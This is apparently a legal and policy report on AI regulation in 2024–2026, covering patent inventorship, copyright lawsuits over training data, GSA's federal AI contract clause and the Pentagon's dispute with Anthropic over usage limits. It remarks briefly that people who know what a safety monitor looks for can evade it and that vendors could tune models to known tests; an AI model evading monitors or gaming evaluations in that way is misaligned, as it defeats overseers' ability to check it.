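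In February 2024 the USPTO said that inventions made with AI can be patented if at least one person contributed significantly to each claim, a test it borrowed from cases about human co-inventors. USPTO Director John Squires replaced that guidance with a simpler version in November 2025. It treats an AI system as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a database, and the test is whether a person conceived the invention, meaning they formed a definite idea of the complete invention. The co-inventor test now applies only when several people worked on the invention.

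The new guidance sounds friendlier to AI but may be stricter in some cases. Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a particular protein, gets one, and confirms in the laboratory that it works. Under the 2024 test, the chemist could argue that designing the request and refining the result were a significant contribution. Under the new test, the chemist has to claim to have conceived the molecule, although the idea came from the software. The USPTO rarely questions who is named as inventor on an application, so the problem would surface in a lawsuit, where a competitor could demand the chemist's chat records and the judge could again disregard the guidance.

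Most other countries also refuse to recognize DABUS as an inventor. The EPO's Legal Board of Appeal rejected it in 2021, the UK Supreme Court in 2023 and Japan's Intellectual Property High Court in 2025. An Australian judge accepted it in 2021, but an appeal court reversed that decision the next year. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice also required a human inventor, but it let Thaler name himself and add that DABUS had been involved. South Africa granted a patent in 2021, but its office checks only the formalities. Outside such systems, nobody can patent a method that a model devises with no human conception, so its owner must choose between publishing it and keeping it secret.

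### Patents on safety methods

There seems to be no reliable count of AI safety patents. Patent offices sort applications by technology and have no category for AI safety, and a keyword search would also return patents on car brakes and factory alarms. Counts of all AI patents, in which China has led the United States since 2021, do not show how many concern safety. The effect of patents on safety work therefore has to be inferred from patent rules.

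Under those rules, safety evaluations are harder to patent than safeguards. A typical evaluation gives a model prompts, grades the answers and reports a score. The Federal Circuit has repeatedly held that collecting information, analyzing it and displaying the result is an abstract idea, and *Dental Monitoring* fell into that category. A tool that monitors an AI agent and blocks dangerous actions has a better chance. Kim's memo lists a virus scanner and a system that analyzes network traffic to detect suspicious activity among its examples of eligible software, and the court has upheld patents on both. A training method that keeps a model from losing its safety training during later updates would closely resemble the one in *Desjardins*.

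A patent can help spread a safety method, because applications are normally published, but the owner can also charge for the method or forbid its use. American law has almost no exception for research, so a university or nonprofit that tested models with a patented method could be sued. A government laboratory is safer, because the patent owner can seek payment from the United States but can't stop the work. ISO and IEC ask the owners of patents that a standard requires to license them on reasonable terms, and leave out the patented method if an owner refuses. This protects users of a future ISO testing standard, but not evaluators who use a patented method outside that standard.

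Developers often prefer secrecy to patents. Monitoring software runs on a company's own servers, so a company would struggle to prove that a rival had copied its method, and a patent would have explained the method to the rival. Unlike a patent, a trade secret has no 20-year limit, and US law gives some protection to a company that used a process commercially for at least a year before somebody else applied to patent it. Secrecy can also help safety, because people who know exactly what a monitor looks for can evade it.

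Recentive warned the Supreme Court that inventors who can't get patents would keep their advances secret. This argument is weaker for safety methods than for most software, because researchers publish many safety methods as papers in the hope that other companies will adopt them. A paper reaches those companies sooner than a patent application would, prevents anyone from later patenting what it describes, and lets readers use the method without paying a license fee.

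## Copyright: a dismissed official and the rulings on training data

The director of the US patent office answers to the president. It is much less clear whether the head of the US Copyright Office does, because her office is part of the Library of Congress, which is formally in the legislative branch. In May 2025 the Trump administration tried to fire her, a day after her office published a report on whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted works without permission. She has kept her job so far. Courts are still deciding whether such training is legal.

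### What the Copyright Office concluded

Copyright gives authors control over copying. A company has to copy a novel to train a model on it, so it needs the author's permission or a legal exception. In the United States the main exception is fair use. A judge weighs four factors to decide whether a use is fair: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. The first factor favors a "transformative" use, which serves a new purpose and doesn't simply replace the original.

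On May 9, 2025, the Copyright Office released a "pre-publication" version of the third part of its AI study, which covers infringement, fair use and licensing (Jenner & Block, *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*). The Office found that companies presumptively infringe when they copy works into training data (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *Generative AI training may not qualify for the fair use defense*, 2025). It also thought that a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, could raise separate copyright concerns because they reflect patterns from the works.

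The Office refused to give a general answer on fair use. It wrote that training on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025), but it treated this as a matter of degree. A model trained on novels is more transformative if it removes hate speech from a website than if it writes novels for the same readers, because its purpose differs more from that of the originals. The Office rejected the argument that training is like human reading, because people remember books imperfectly and can't write thousands of new ones in a day. It expected some training to qualify as fair use and some not, and it considered the weakest case to be a company that uses pirated works to make competing products when it could have bought a license.

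The Office's most disputed idea concerns the fourth factor. Judges usually ask whether people buy the copy instead of the original. According to PPC Land's *US Copyright Office releases major AI training report amid intensifying copyright debate*, the Office also counted "market dilution", in which AI systems produce so much competing material that human authors earn less, even if no single output copies their work. The Office acknowledged that this was uncharted territory. It advised the government to let the licensing market develop without intervention.

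### The firing and the lawsuit

Trump dismissed the librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, on May 8. The report came out on May 9, and on May 10 the White House told Shira Perlmutter, the register of copyrights, that her job was over. Trump then named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general and his former defense lawyer, as acting librarian.

The message to Perlmutter gave no reason. Representative Joseph Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the Library, said the timing was no coincidence and linked the dismissal to Elon Musk's interest in training AI on copyrighted works. The order of events and Trump's later remarks support that inference. On July 23, 2025, the day he released the AI Action Plan, Trump argued that an AI program can't succeed if it has to pay for every book and article it learns from, and that China does not pay. The plan didn't mention copyright.

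Some evidence suggests that the report did not cause the firing. Hayden's removal came before the report, so the administration was already replacing the Library's leadership. Her removal may even have led the Office to release the report sooner, although the Office said it did so because Congress and others had asked for it (Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*). After the firing, Trump also shared a post by a conservative lawyer, Mike Davis, who accused "tech bros" of trying to steal from creators. The firing came a day after the report, and the president opposes payment for training. It is reasonable to infer that the report caused the firing, but no court has heard evidence on this.

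Perlmutter sued that month. She argued that Blanche was not validly appointed librarian and that he had no power to fire her because she works for the legislature. The administration's best reply is that she also exercises executive power, for example by issuing regulations, and that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated the Library as part of the executive branch in a 2012 case. A trial judge declined to protect her job during the lawsuit. In September 2025 the D.C. Circuit disagreed, 2–1, and the majority was troubled by the "alleged" interference with her advice to Congress.

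On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to let the administration remove Perlmutter while her case continues. Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) quotes the justices as saying that the two-sentence order was "not a ruling on the merits". A day earlier, they had widened the president's power to fire members of agency boards but given members of the Federal Reserve some protection. Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* reports that the administration has since gone back to the D.C. Circuit and argues that the Federal Reserve decision doesn't help her.

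The Office had promised a final report with no substantive changes. Two months after the firing it had not issued one, and HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office releases pre-publication version of third report on generative AI* (2025) found it unclear how far the text would become policy. The report's unsettled status has a limited effect on lawsuits, because the Office's opinions can persuade judges but do not bind them.

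### Two judges, two views of market harm

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within three days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the developer of the Claude models. Judge William Alsup called the training exceedingly transformative and ruled that it was fair use. He also accepted that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them. But the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, and Alsup held that this was not fair use, regardless of how it later used the books.

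In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against thirteen authors whose books Meta had used to train its Llama models. He too found the use highly transformative. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, but they had offered no evidence of it. Even prompts designed to extract the books got no more than about 50 words of any one book from Llama.

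The judges disagreed about what counts as harm. Suppose a model never repeats a romance writer's text, but thousands of people use it to write romance novels and sell them for a dollar each. Alsup would see the writer's complaint as no different from objecting that schools teach children to write well, because the new books compete with hers without copying them. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison, since a school does not let one person produce countless books with almost no effort. He expected authors to win in many cases if they had good evidence that such books dilute the market for their work.

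Alsup's view follows the longer tradition, because copyright has never protected authors from competitors who write their own books. Chhabria's is closer to the words of the statute, which requires courts to consider how the use affects the market for the work. The use here is the copying that makes the flood of new books possible. Both judges rejected the authors' other argument, that they had lost license fees for training, because a fair use needs no license.

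### What the Bartz settlement paid for

Alsup's ruling on the pirated library left Anthropic facing a trial on damages. US law allows between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work, depending largely on how deliberate the infringement was. For the roughly 480,000 books in the case, damages could have ranged from $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees, and to destroy the pirated files. The authors gave up claims over past conduct for the listed books, but not over Claude's outputs or anything Anthropic did later.

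*AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for companies that train on unlicensed material. That description is too broad, because the claim Anthropic had to settle concerned piracy. Alsup's ruling would have favored a competitor that bought and scanned its books.

### The first appeal ruling

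On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross, a startup that has since closed, had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, many with questions based on headnotes, the short summaries that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its Westlaw database. The trial judge found that 2,243 headnotes had clearly been copied.

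Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to the public court opinions to deserve protection, and that it had used them only for training and never showed them to customers. The court rejected both arguments. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the material for a highly similar purpose. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes her calling the use "minimally transformative at best". Training was only a step toward a product that served the same purpose as Westlaw at a similar price.

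The table shows how each trial judge assessed the four fair use factors. The Ross column is based on Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit probes fair use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

| Factor | Bartz (training only) | Kadrey | Ross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For Anthropic | For Meta | For Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | For the authors | For the authors | For Ross |
| Amount copied | For Anthropic | For Meta | For Ross |
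| Market effect | For Anthropic | For Meta, for lack of evidence | For Thomson Reuters |

In all three cases, the side that won on purpose and market effect won the argument over fair use.

Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect a sentence if its idea can be expressed in only a few ways. This is a real concern for headnotes, which have to state the law accurately and usually follow the judge's own language. On the rights holders' side, Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) predicts trouble for chatbot makers.

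Mills goes further and reports a general rule against fair use wherever a market for training licenses exists or is emerging. Thomson Reuters had argued that Ross harmed such a market (Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*), but the judges called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's product was not generative AI. The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect others to test the ruling's reasoning in pending AI lawsuits almost immediately.

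The most important of these is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling about a dozen combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft by authors and publishers, including The New York Times. The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial. The companies argue that their models learn from works without reproducing them, and the publishers call the training unlicensed copying that yields competing products (Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

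The thirteen authors in *Kadrey* also want a higher court to decide. In June 2026 they asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, because judges had already reached different results (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). As of November, Williams (2026) considered the question unsettled nationally in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. Harfield (2026) counted eight more AI copyright lawsuits filed that month in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*.

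### Did judges follow the president?

AI companies have won the two main rulings on chatbots, as Trump wanted, but he deserves little credit for it. Alsup and Chhabria, both appointed by Democratic presidents, ruled a month before he set out his view. In the *Ross* case, the AI company lost before the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, a Trump appointee. It lost again before three appeal judges, including Emil Bove, who is also a Trump appointee and another of his former defense lawyers.

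The administration has now filed a brief in the New York case, a step open to any outsider. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it is one of 20 briefs OpenAI quotes in support of fair use. Several of the briefs attack the market dilution theory that Perlmutter's office put forward. Stein allowed 56 outside briefs on both sides, and he doesn't have to give the government's more weight than the others.

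### The same question in other countries

Courts abroad can't apply American fair use. Britain has a narrower set of exceptions. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access and the owner hasn't opted out.

| Case | Court and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | High Court, London, November 2025 | Is an image model an "infringing copy" when someone brings it into Britain? | No, because it does not store the photographs |
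| GEMA v. OpenAI | Munich Regional Court I, November 2025 | Does a model that can repeat song lyrics contain copies of them? | Yes, and the data mining exception does not cover them |
| Like Company v. Google | EU Court of Justice, referred by a Hungarian court in April 2025 | Does a chatbot maker need a press publisher's permission for training, or for answers that repeat its articles? | Apparently still pending |
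| Ultraman | Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, December 2024 | Is a platform liable when users train and share add-on models that draw a protected character? | Yes, for contributing to infringement |

The British judgment gives little guidance on training because Getty, a photo agency, dropped its training claim during the trial. It couldn't prove that Stability had trained its model, Stable Diffusion, in Britain. Getty's remaining argument that the finished model was an illegal copy failed, and it won only a limited trademark claim over images that reproduced its watermarks. A company can apparently avoid a British claim about training by renting computers abroad to train its models.

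A week later the Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. Simple prompts had made OpenAI's models repeat the lyrics of nine German songs nearly word for word. The judges concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics and so contained copies of them. In their view, data mining means analyzing works, and keeping a copy inside the product goes beyond that. They also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, although users typed the prompts.

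These rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the London judge found that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's pictures, while the Munich judges saw lyrics that the model had reproduced. A developer that prevents memorization would be in a better position in either court. The Court of Justice's answer in *Like Company* will matter more across the EU, since national courts there must follow it.

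The Chinese rulings only partly support Trump's claim that China doesn't pay. Courts in Guangzhou and Hangzhou held AI platforms liable for pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. In February 2024 the Guangzhou court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), partly because the company had no complaint channel and did not warn users about infringement. The court refused to make the company remove the character from the training data, since the company had not trained the model itself. The Hangzhou courts ordered a platform to pay 30,000 yuan and were more tolerant of training than of outputs. CADE's *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions* notes that Chinese rules for generative AI also require companies to respect intellectual property, but awards this small are unlikely to change how a large developer trains its models.

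### What the lawsuits revealed about training data

Most developers no longer publish a list of what they trained on, but a lawsuit can force them to disclose some of it. The public learned from *Bartz* that Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, and from *Kadrey* that Meta employees had discussed the legal risk of a pirate library before using it. In another case, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. A California judge told its lawyers that this "seems rather fanciful to me" (Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*). But most of the evidence stays under court secrecy orders, so only the opposing lawyers and experts can read it.

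A settlement stops a lawsuit from making more information public. Anthropic settled with the authors about three months before its trial, where its staff would probably have had to testify in public. The authors did get a searchable list of the books, which is more than most settlements produce. When Universal Music settled with the AI music company Udio in October 2025, the two announced a joint product and kept the financial terms private.

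The EU's AI Act instead requires all developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' opt-outs. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, the summary must identify the main datasets and the most heavily used 10% of the websites the developer scraped. These requirements took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for older models. California has also passed a disclosure law.

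Respecting copyright doesn't make a model safer, since a developer could license every book it used and still release a model that helps people break into computers. The disclosures could help safety evaluators a little, who need to know whether a model saw the test questions during training and whether its data included dangerous material, such as laboratory instructions for making pathogens. But a list of websites is too coarse to settle either question. The lawsuits may also have made developers less open, because a company that publishes its full dataset gives potential plaintiffs a list of works to sue over.

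## US federal purchasing: from presidential order to contract clause

President Trump can direct what federal agencies buy, though he cannot decide for judges what counts as fair use. On July 23, 2025, the day he released the AI Action Plan, he signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Its main requirement, that chatbots be politically neutral, took almost fifteen months to become a standard contract clause. In that time officials tightened the requirement, then loosened it, and for a while added a much larger one that was not in the order.

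### The order and the budget office's memoranda

The order covers large language models (LLMs) and sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and to admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The neutrality principle requires it to be a nonpartisan tool. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that developers should not build into a model's answers, but it allows partisan judgments that a user asks for or can readily see. According to PolicyRisk, a service that summarizes federal documents, a vendor can also comply by disclosing its evaluations, its specifications or the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). A vendor could therefore satisfy much of the neutrality principle through disclosure.

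The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, turns such orders into instructions for agencies. It had already issued a general memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, in April 2025, instructing agencies to use American AI as much as possible, avoid dependence on a single vendor and stop vendors from training models on nonpublic government data without consent. The order gave OMB 120 days to write guidance on the new principles. OMB issued it as M-26-04 on December 11, three weeks late, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

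M-26-04 relies mostly on paperwork. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) lists documents that agencies must request, including a model card or similar summary of the training process, known risks and test scores. Agencies must also ask for the vendor's acceptable use policy and a way for users to report biased answers. They may request more detail on training and evaluations, but ExecutiveGov notes that they should avoid demanding a model's weights. Where practicable, agencies must also add the principles to existing contracts, and the memo expires on December 11, 2027 (Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*). The risk summaries and test scores are useful for safety whatever one thinks of the order's politics, although the vendor chooses which scores to report.

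### Three versions of one clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys on behalf of other agencies and runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts with thousands of sellers. On March 6, 2026, it proposed a standard AI clause for that catalog, GSAR 552.239-7001. It gave sellers two weeks to comment and did not publish the draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. After objections, it extended the deadline to April 3 and delayed adding the clause (GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026)). GSA published a heavily revised draft in the Federal Register on June 17, with comments due by August 3.

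GSA received more than 75 comments that summer and issued the final text in late September. It adopted the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations for a whole category of contracts before finishing a formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The clause took effect on October 19, and GSA planned to add it to the catalog contracts in an update scheduled for November 6 (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). A formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, is still to come.

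| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any AI that a contractor supplies or uses for the contract | LLMs that process government data, except in common products such as word processors | LLM products that the government buys, including document tools |
| License | "Any lawful Government purpose"; no refusals based on vendor policy | Purposes stated in the contract; commercially available features | No reported change from June |
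| Conflict with vendor's terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited | "Maximize" use of US-run models; no parts under the control of adversary governments | Foreign-control terms need not pass down to fully open models |
| Government tests | At any time, by undisclosed methods | Same, but GSA must reveal the method if it penalizes a vendor for bias | Right to test remains |
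| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Contractor must "ensure" it | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | No cap | Cap set in each contract | At most 25% of the affected order |

Besides the broad license, the March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), provided that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. This was the draft's most far-reaching provision, and it had little to do with ideology. Vendors did not have to retrain their models, so the provision would have affected the filters, system prompts and terms of use with which companies rule out certain uses. Neither the order nor M-26-04 had called for this. M-26-04 tells agencies to collect each vendor's acceptable use policy, which makes little sense if the contract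 overrides it. GSA published the draft in the same week that the Pentagon penalized the developer Anthropic for refusing similar terms.

In June, GSA dropped the ban on refusals and replaced the license. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, point out that the new license covers only the features a vendor sells commercially. A company whose ordinary product refuses to write malware can therefore sell the government the same product. The clause still takes priority over the vendor's own terms, so a vendor whose website terms let it train on customers' prompts cannot rely on those terms to train on a federal agency's prompts.

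GSA's March draft went further than the budget office on foreign AI, turning M-25-22's preference for American systems into a ban on any component that a non-US entity made, developed or controlled. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) showed how hard that ban would be to apply to a system with training data labeled in Kenya, chips made in Taiwan and open-source parts from several countries. In June GSA returned to a preference, restoring the word "maximize," and kept a ban only on components controlled by governments that the United States lists as adversaries, including China and Russia. The final clause eases the rules for fully open models, whose training data and code are public, but not for open-weight models. A product built on GLM-5.2, one of the Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tested, would therefore probably still be banned.

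The neutrality duty, by contrast, was the only part of the June draft that was stricter than the March one, according to Pullin and colleagues, because contractors now had to "ensure" neutrality and could no longer plead reasonable commercial efforts. The March draft had also left out the order's exception for judgments that a user requests or can see. Software companies objected that nobody can guarantee that a language model's answers are true (NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban*). GSA gave way, and in the final clause the phrase "unbiased AI principles" remains mainly in a duty to hand over documents on request.

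One change in the final text favored the government. Earlier drafts allowed GSA to suspend a system until the vendor fixed its performance problems. The final text allows the government to suspend use "at any time", and the sentence no longer mentions performance problems.

### What a small reseller must promise

Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs through the GSA catalog. Suppose the tool sends each document to a large developer's model, and the company accepted the developer's standard terms by clicking a button. The company cannot negotiate those terms or inspect the model.

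The March draft would have made the company responsible for the developer's compliance with the entire clause. The company would have had to promise that the model contained no foreign components and never refused a request for policy reasons, and that the developer would delete all VA data when the contract ended. The June draft divided the supply chain into four roles and required the company to put a supplementary clause into its agreements with the firms in those roles. BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected that contractors cannot "flow up" such duties to developers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors integrate other companies' models and so cannot guarantee neutrality.

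The final clause is easier to comply with. The company must make its best efforts to vet its suppliers, keep records of this and collect their written assurances. It must also report a material violation within 72 hours. But the clause defines a subcontractor as any supplier that handles government data under the contract. The developer receives the VA's documents, so the company must still get it to accept the relevant terms. Large developers may well offer a government service with matching terms, probably at a higher price. Otherwise, the company could run an open-weight model on its own servers. The model's creator would then not handle VA data or have to accept any terms, but the rules on foreign control would still apply.

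The company also risks a lawsuit. M-26-04 describes compliance as "material to contract eligibility and payment", which is close to the test that courts use under the False Claims Act, the law against billing the government dishonestly. In the worst case, if the company billed the VA $20,000 a month for a year while knowing that its assurances were false, a court could treat the whole $240,000 as the government's loss and triple it to $720,000. Penalties of roughly $14,000 or more for each of the twelve invoices would bring the total to nearly $890,000. The law covers only companies that know of the falsehood or recklessly ignore it, and the Supreme Court has held that a requirement is not material just because the government labels it so. But any employee who knows of a violation can start a case, and a small firm could struggle to pay even for a successful defense.

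### Testing and public data

The best argument for the clause is that it gives ordinary buyers a contractual right to test the products they buy. NIST's testing center needs a developer's agreement to evaluate a closed American model, but under the clause an agency can test a product as its own employees use it, whenever it wants. Agencies can test for bias, truthfulness and safety, and the March draft also required vendors to provide tools for running the tests automatically.

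One-time tests can go out of date because vendors keep changing their models, so the clause also requires the contractor to tell the government within seven days if a change materially weakens the model's safety guardrails, increases bias or makes answers less truthful. The March draft asked vendors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new model, and 15 days with a minor one, before withdrawing the old one. During that time, an agency could run the same questions through both models and compare the answers. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies copy the final clause's combination of notice, early access and testing by the buyer. If they did, testing before each update could become a normal commercial term without any new law.

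Secrecy limits how much others can learn from these tests. The government has a good reason to hide its questions, because vendors could tune their models to them. It has a weaker reason to hide its method. The national AI institutes got different scores from one model just by prompting it differently, so a vendor that fails an undisclosed test cannot tell whether the failure came from its model or the test. GSA could publish how it counts attempts and grades answers, and keep only the questions private.

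The protections for government data have drawn broader support. The March draft barred vendors from using this data to train models or plan their marketing, restricted their staff's access to it, and required vendors to let agencies export everything in open formats. The final clause also protects the "government usage context", meaning records that reveal how the government works. For example, a series of prompts about one port could show where customs officers plan their next inspection, even if no single prompt does. The wording resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed at GSA's listening session in July. Privacy groups also welcomed the changes. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called the final clause a stronger foundation for safeguarding government data, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will,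 2026).

### Safety policies and political conformity

The strongest criticism of the March draft was that it would have overridden developers' safety policies. The government's best defense is that laws already bind federal officials, and a company that nobody elected should not decide which lawful tasks an agency may perform. A vendor could also change its policy mid-contract and leave the agency without a tool it depends on.

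That defense overlooks one reason models refuse requests. Baker Botts notes that developers often block a subject because the model gives unreliable answers about it. A model might decline to calculate a child's dose of a dangerous drug, for example. The ban on refusals would have forced the vendor to remove that block, even though another paragraph required truthful answers. The law also barely addresses many uses of AI so far, so "lawful" can include things no legislature has considered.

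GSA resolved most of this objection by withdrawing the ban. EPIC, a privacy group that criticized other parts of the June draft, listed the change among the draft's improvements. Some risk remains because the license depends on the purposes written into each contract. A contracting officer could describe those purposes very broadly, and the clause would then override any conflicting usage restriction in the vendor's terms. The vendor would have to notice the broad wording before signing.

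The objection about political conformity has lost less of its force. A buyer can reasonably want neutrality, since a citizen who asks a government chatbot about benefits should not get a partisan lecture. The problem is who defines neutrality. If someone asks a housing agency's chatbot why lenders reject some groups of applicants more often than others, one administration might regard an answer that mentions discrimination as ideological, and the next might object if the answer left it out. The final clause lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" without defining the term. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that the term could become code for refusing to work with a vendor over content that officials dislike.

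Tillipman greeted the removal of most of the neutrality language with "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an administration could still interpret the remaining words to suit its agenda, but that the shorter text gave it less opportunity. That seems right for the contractor's written duty, but the power to suspend a system at any time, combined with a secret test, leaves more room for pressure than the phrase "reasonable efforts" suggests. A developer that depends on federal sales may decide to avoid a subject for all its customers, not only the government. Companies could also cut back on testing for demographic bias, which some state laws encourage, if they feared that officials would call the corrections ideological.

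Trump's aim therefore reached the clause late and in a changed form. But the order still binds agencies, and M-26-04 requires them to address the principles in their contracts, so an agency could write a stricter term than GSA's. Letting vendors comply through disclosure, as the order does, would have served safety better than any of GSA's neutrality duties, because an evaluator can use a published system prompt but can hardly check a promise to be objective.

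### Purchasing terms in Europe and China

Foreign governments have no legal reason to copy GSA. Purchasing specifications fall under the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement, not its rules on international standards. The agreement, whose members include the United States and the EU but not China, limits discrimination against suppliers from other member countries, with an exception for national security. A European developer such as Mistral might therefore be able to challenge GSA's preference for models run by American companies, at least for purchases the agreement covers.

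In Europe, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission has written model contract clauses for AI, based on terms the city of Amsterdam developed for its own purchases. The network revised the clauses in March 2025 to match the AI Act. Public bodies can choose a full version for high-risk systems or a lighter one for other AI. The full version requires a supplier to manage risks, document its data, allow human oversight and accept audits. Unlike the GSA clause, the European terms are voluntary and include neither a political neutrality test nor a preference for domestic suppliers. They let customers enforce the AI Act's safety duties, which could help while the EU's own deadlines for high-risk systems are still a year or more away.

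A company that sells in both the US and the EU faces less conflict than it would have in March. Baker Botts had warned that the EU might require safeguards that GSA prohibited as "discretionary policies", but GSA has since dropped its ban on refusals. The June draft still requires vendors to disclose, within 30 days of award, whether they have modified their models to comply with foreign rules. Disclosure is a small burden, but a vendor might worry that an official would hold its European safeguards against it.

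China favors its own suppliers more openly. Its procurement law has long required agencies to buy domestic goods, and since January 2026 agencies have deducted 20% from the price of domestic products when comparing them with foreign ones. If a Chinese-made server costs 1.1 million yuan and a foreign one costs 1 million, the agency treats the Chinese bid as 880,000 yuan and the Chinese bidder wins on price. Goods that foreign companies manufacture in China can also qualify. The advantage applies to goods, so it matters more for servers and robots than for chatbots. A chatbot for the public has to pass the Chinese security assessment, which includes questions on "core socialist values", regardless of who buys it.

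No foreign government seems to have adopted the GSA clause. Its testing and notice terms are the most likely to spread, and vendors may carry them abroad. A developer with a system for warning American agencies about weaker guardrails could offer the same warnings to a hospital in Canada at little extra cost. Preferences for domestic suppliers can spread too, because each government that adopts one makes it easier for others to justify their own. The political terms are much harder to copy. A ministry in Brazil could reuse the wording on testing rights almost exactly, but its own officials would have to decide what counts as "unsolicited ideological content".

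## The Pentagon and Anthropic: usage limits before two courts

GSA dropped its ban on model refusals before any vendor had to accept it. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded a similar term in military contracts and enforced it. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The government responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one declaration in August 2026, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

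### From a contract term to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defense agencies started using Claude in 2024. By the summer of 2025 Anthropic had a clearance for Top Secret work, after 18 months of vetting, and a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The government does not dispute these facts, which come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military customers used a version called Claude Gov under a looser usage policy than the public's. The policy let them analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it always excluded the two uses that later caused the dispute. Anthropic could enforce those exclusions only as contract terms. It could not see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

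In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The department asked for the right to use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

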